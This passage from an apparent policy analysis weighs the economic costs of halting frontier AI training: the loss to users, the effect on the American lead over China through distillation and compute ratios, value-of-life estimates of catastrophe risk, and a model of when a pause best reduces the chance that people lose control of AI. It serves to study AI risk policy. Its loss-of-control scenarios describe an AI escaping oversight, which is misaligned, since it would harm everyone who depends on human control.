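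The investor assumes that about half of AI's near-term value depends on new frontier training. Under that assumption, AI revenue falls by 2 percent in the first year of the halt and grows by 33 percent in the second, when it is half of what the investor expects without a halt. The second-year growth follows from the assumption, so it is not strong evidence of unused gains.

The best test would be to give some teams new models and keep similar teams on old ones for a year or two, while both kept improving how they worked. Hua's study of the June 2026 order came closest. It found no clear loss among programmers who had to use the previous model, but covered less than three weeks. For now, the evidence makes it plausible that a short halt would have a fairly low cost for users, but gives little support to the idea that existing models could make up for a halt of five or ten years.

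### What a slowdown would do to the American lead

Amodei and others who oppose a unilateral halt fear that China would keep going and take the lead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes former White House adviser David Sacks as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". If Chinese developers advance at the same speed whatever Americans do, a six-month American halt would eliminate a six-month lead.

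ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, disputed that assumption in December 2026, comparing Chinese developers to cyclists who save effort by riding close behind the leader. It argued that they train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy methods that Americans have already tested, and buy training materials after the price has fallen, so they would lose some of this help if American developers slowed down.

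ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers couldn't follow American models. It relies largely on work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese developers make up half of that lead through distillation. ChinaTalk suspects they make up more, because distillation is only one way to follow American models. It also thinks the true American lead is about two months longer than public releases suggest, because American companies often keep their best models private at first.

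These numbers allow a rough estimate of the loss from a limit on American computing power. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to about 3.25 months.

| American advantage in computing power | Lead if China couldn't follow | Lead if following recovers half | Lead if following always recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
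| 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

If the United States gave up half its computing power, it would keep between half and three-quarters of its present lead. This supports ChinaTalk's conclusion that such a limit would reduce the lead by "a chunk" but not eliminate it. Giving up three-quarters of the computing power could eliminate the lead, depending on how much Chinese developers still benefited from following American ones. The arithmetic also assumes that computing power has the same effect at every level and that Chinese developers don't respond by spending more.

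ChinaTalk is more optimistic about delaying releases. If American companies tested each model privately for another six months, Chinese developers would also wait six months longer to copy it, so the real gap between the two countries' models might stay the same or grow. This depends on keeping the models secret, and spies can steal weights or methods before a release. Customers would also wait longer, and during the delay the best Chinese models might match the best American ones on sale. ChinaTalk doubts, though, that the revenue American companies lost would necessarily go to Chinese companies.

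A complete American halt is a harder case because Chinese developers would still catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would take about a year.

#### Objections to the argument

Chinese developers might need less help than ChinaTalk argues, because they are good at getting results from few chips. ChinaTalk replies that companies with more chips can run more experiments, so they should find more improvements, and that Chinese discoveries also spread to the United States. This is sensible, but it doesn't show how quickly Chinese developers would improve if they had nobody to follow.

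American companies are also making their models harder to copy. Anthropic says its new safeguards may have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its testers used to recover a model's hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now succeed in under 1 percent. If these measures last, the American lead should grow, but Chinese developers would then lose less from a slowdown because they would already be getting less help from American models. Much copying will probably continue, because resellers provide access to Claude through foreign accounts, and a programming model's actions remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers have copied most in programming, which is also the skill that helps most in building the next model.

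The November 2026 export rule may give the United States more room to slow down. According to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's computing power for AI, and smuggled chips provide another fifth. Losing the rented quarter would raise the American computing advantage from 16 times to about 21 times, which adds a little over a month to the American lead by the same arithmetic. Tencent has already said its model training will slow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could grow to nine months. But Chinese companies have stockpiles and may find other places to rent, so the effect may not last.

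A lead in models may also matter less than how countries use them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that China's best chance is to put slightly weaker AI into factories, robots and weapons faster than the United States does. A halt on training would not prevent this. The same essay estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years, while the Institute for Progress's figures imply about 11 months. Since estimates of the existing lead differ this much, nobody can say with confidence how many months the United States could slow down without losing it.

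### What a lower risk of catastrophe is worth

These costs have to be weighed against the harm a halt might prevent. Economists usually value safety by asking what people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their risk by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American regulators use roughly that figure for the value of a life.

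Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies the value placed on a life to the risk from AI. As Gilson (2026) explains, if one values a life at $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. Output per person in the United States is about $86,000 a year. On this reasoning, Americans should be willing to give up more than a year's output to remove a 1 percent risk that AI kills everyone.

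According to the newsletter Platypus Economics, Jones is on leave from Stanford and working at Anthropic, but he wrote the papers behind this argument before he moved. Anthropic sells frontier models and also campaigns for more attention to their dangers, so it isn't obvious which answer would suit the company.

Jones's method can be combined with RAND's estimate. Sytsma calculates that giving up Agent World until 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's output, depending on society's attitude to risk. That is about $103,000 to $241,000 per American. If a life is valued at $10 million, reducing each person's risk of death by 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points would provide benefits of that size.

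This is a surprisingly small reduction in risk to justify giving up autonomous AI for two decades, and a short halt would need a much smaller one. But a halt that only postponed a 10 percent risk by two years would give people two more years of safety without removing the risk. The $10 million figure may also be too high for large risks, because it comes from choices about small ones, such as those that airbags reduce, and people can't pay several years' income at once. On the other hand, the calculation ignores everyone not yet born, whom many supporters of a halt care about most.

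It also treats AI only as a source of money and danger, although AI might also save lives. Suppose better models would reduce each person's yearly risk of dying from 0.9 to 0.8 percent. A halt that delayed those models by two years would add 0.2 percentage points to each person's risk of death, so it would save lives on balance only if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by more than that. If AI could halve deaths from disease, the halt would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by several times as much.

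The answer also depends on how much people value being very rich. Platypus Economics considers an AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of ending civilisation. After 40 years, people would be about 45 times richer if they survived, but there is a one-in-three chance that they would not. The gamble is worth taking if every 10 percent rise in income improves life by the same amount, but it is a very bad one if extra wealth eventually stops improving life very much. Economists can't settle this with data, because nobody has lived in a society 45 times richer than the United States.

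Jones also ran 10 million simulations of how much the country should spend on reducing AI risk. The average was slightly more than 8 percent of national output, and he concludes that the right amount is at least 1 percent, or over $310 billion a year. But in about a third of the simulations, the best amount was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending didn't work. A halt would likewise not be worth its cost if the risk were negligible or the halt didn't work. Jones's estimates are also for spending on safety, which may reduce risk much more cheaply than stopping development does.

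### When a delay reduces risk most

Gan's model of the 18-month period shows why timing matters. It includes two kinds of danger. One comes from using a powerful model, and increases with every month the model is in use. The other comes from training a stronger model, and doesn't depend on how quickly the developer gets there. A pause stops the second danger but not the first. It also gives safety researchers time to learn how to make later models safer. A month's delay therefore reduces risk only if

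**the share of later danger that a month of safety research removes × the danger still ahead > the danger of using the present model for another month**

At the start, the present model is fairly safe and most of the danger lies ahead. In Gan's main example, the chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI is 75 percent at full speed, and the first month of delay reduces it to about 72 percent. Later months of delay reduce the risk by less. From month 15.9, a delay increases the risk, because the present model is already dangerous and there is little left for new safety research to protect against.

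In the main example, an immediate pause is best, but a later one can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and lessons from early models go out of date. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start a one-year pause is month 9.2. Starting then reduces the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause.

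These results largely reflect other people's judgments. Gan took the 75 percent probability from the AI Futures Project and chose the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause would reduce that probability to 40 percent, the project's guess for strict regulation. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are much lower, at 5 to 10 percent. If the probability is 5 percent, all else equal, the first month of delay reduces it by about 0.4 percentage points. If losing control meant that everybody died, Jones's method would value that reduction at about $40,000 a person, over five times monthly US output per person. The comparison depends on the assumed productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured.

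Safety research also has a cost for customers. Gan considers a rule that limits the monthly risk and caps the total delay at a year. Under this rule, customers lose 4.1 percent of the value of AI services over five years if safety research is as productive as the main example assumes, and 13 percent if the rule has to allow for the possibility that the research is about a third less productive. Over the first two years, they lose about half the value in the first case and all of it in the second.

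A government could also increase safety research without slowing development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that moving computing power from customers to safety researchers could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent. Customers would lose 11.5 percent of their services over the 18 months, or about two months of average service. No new model would be delayed, so the developer would not fall behind a rival.

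If safety research produced nothing useful, slowing development would be worse than not slowing it, because customers would lose those services and the risk would stay the same. In one of Gan's examples, a rule that moves computing power away from building stronger models delays the final model by a year and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer using dangerous models that nobody has learned to make safer.
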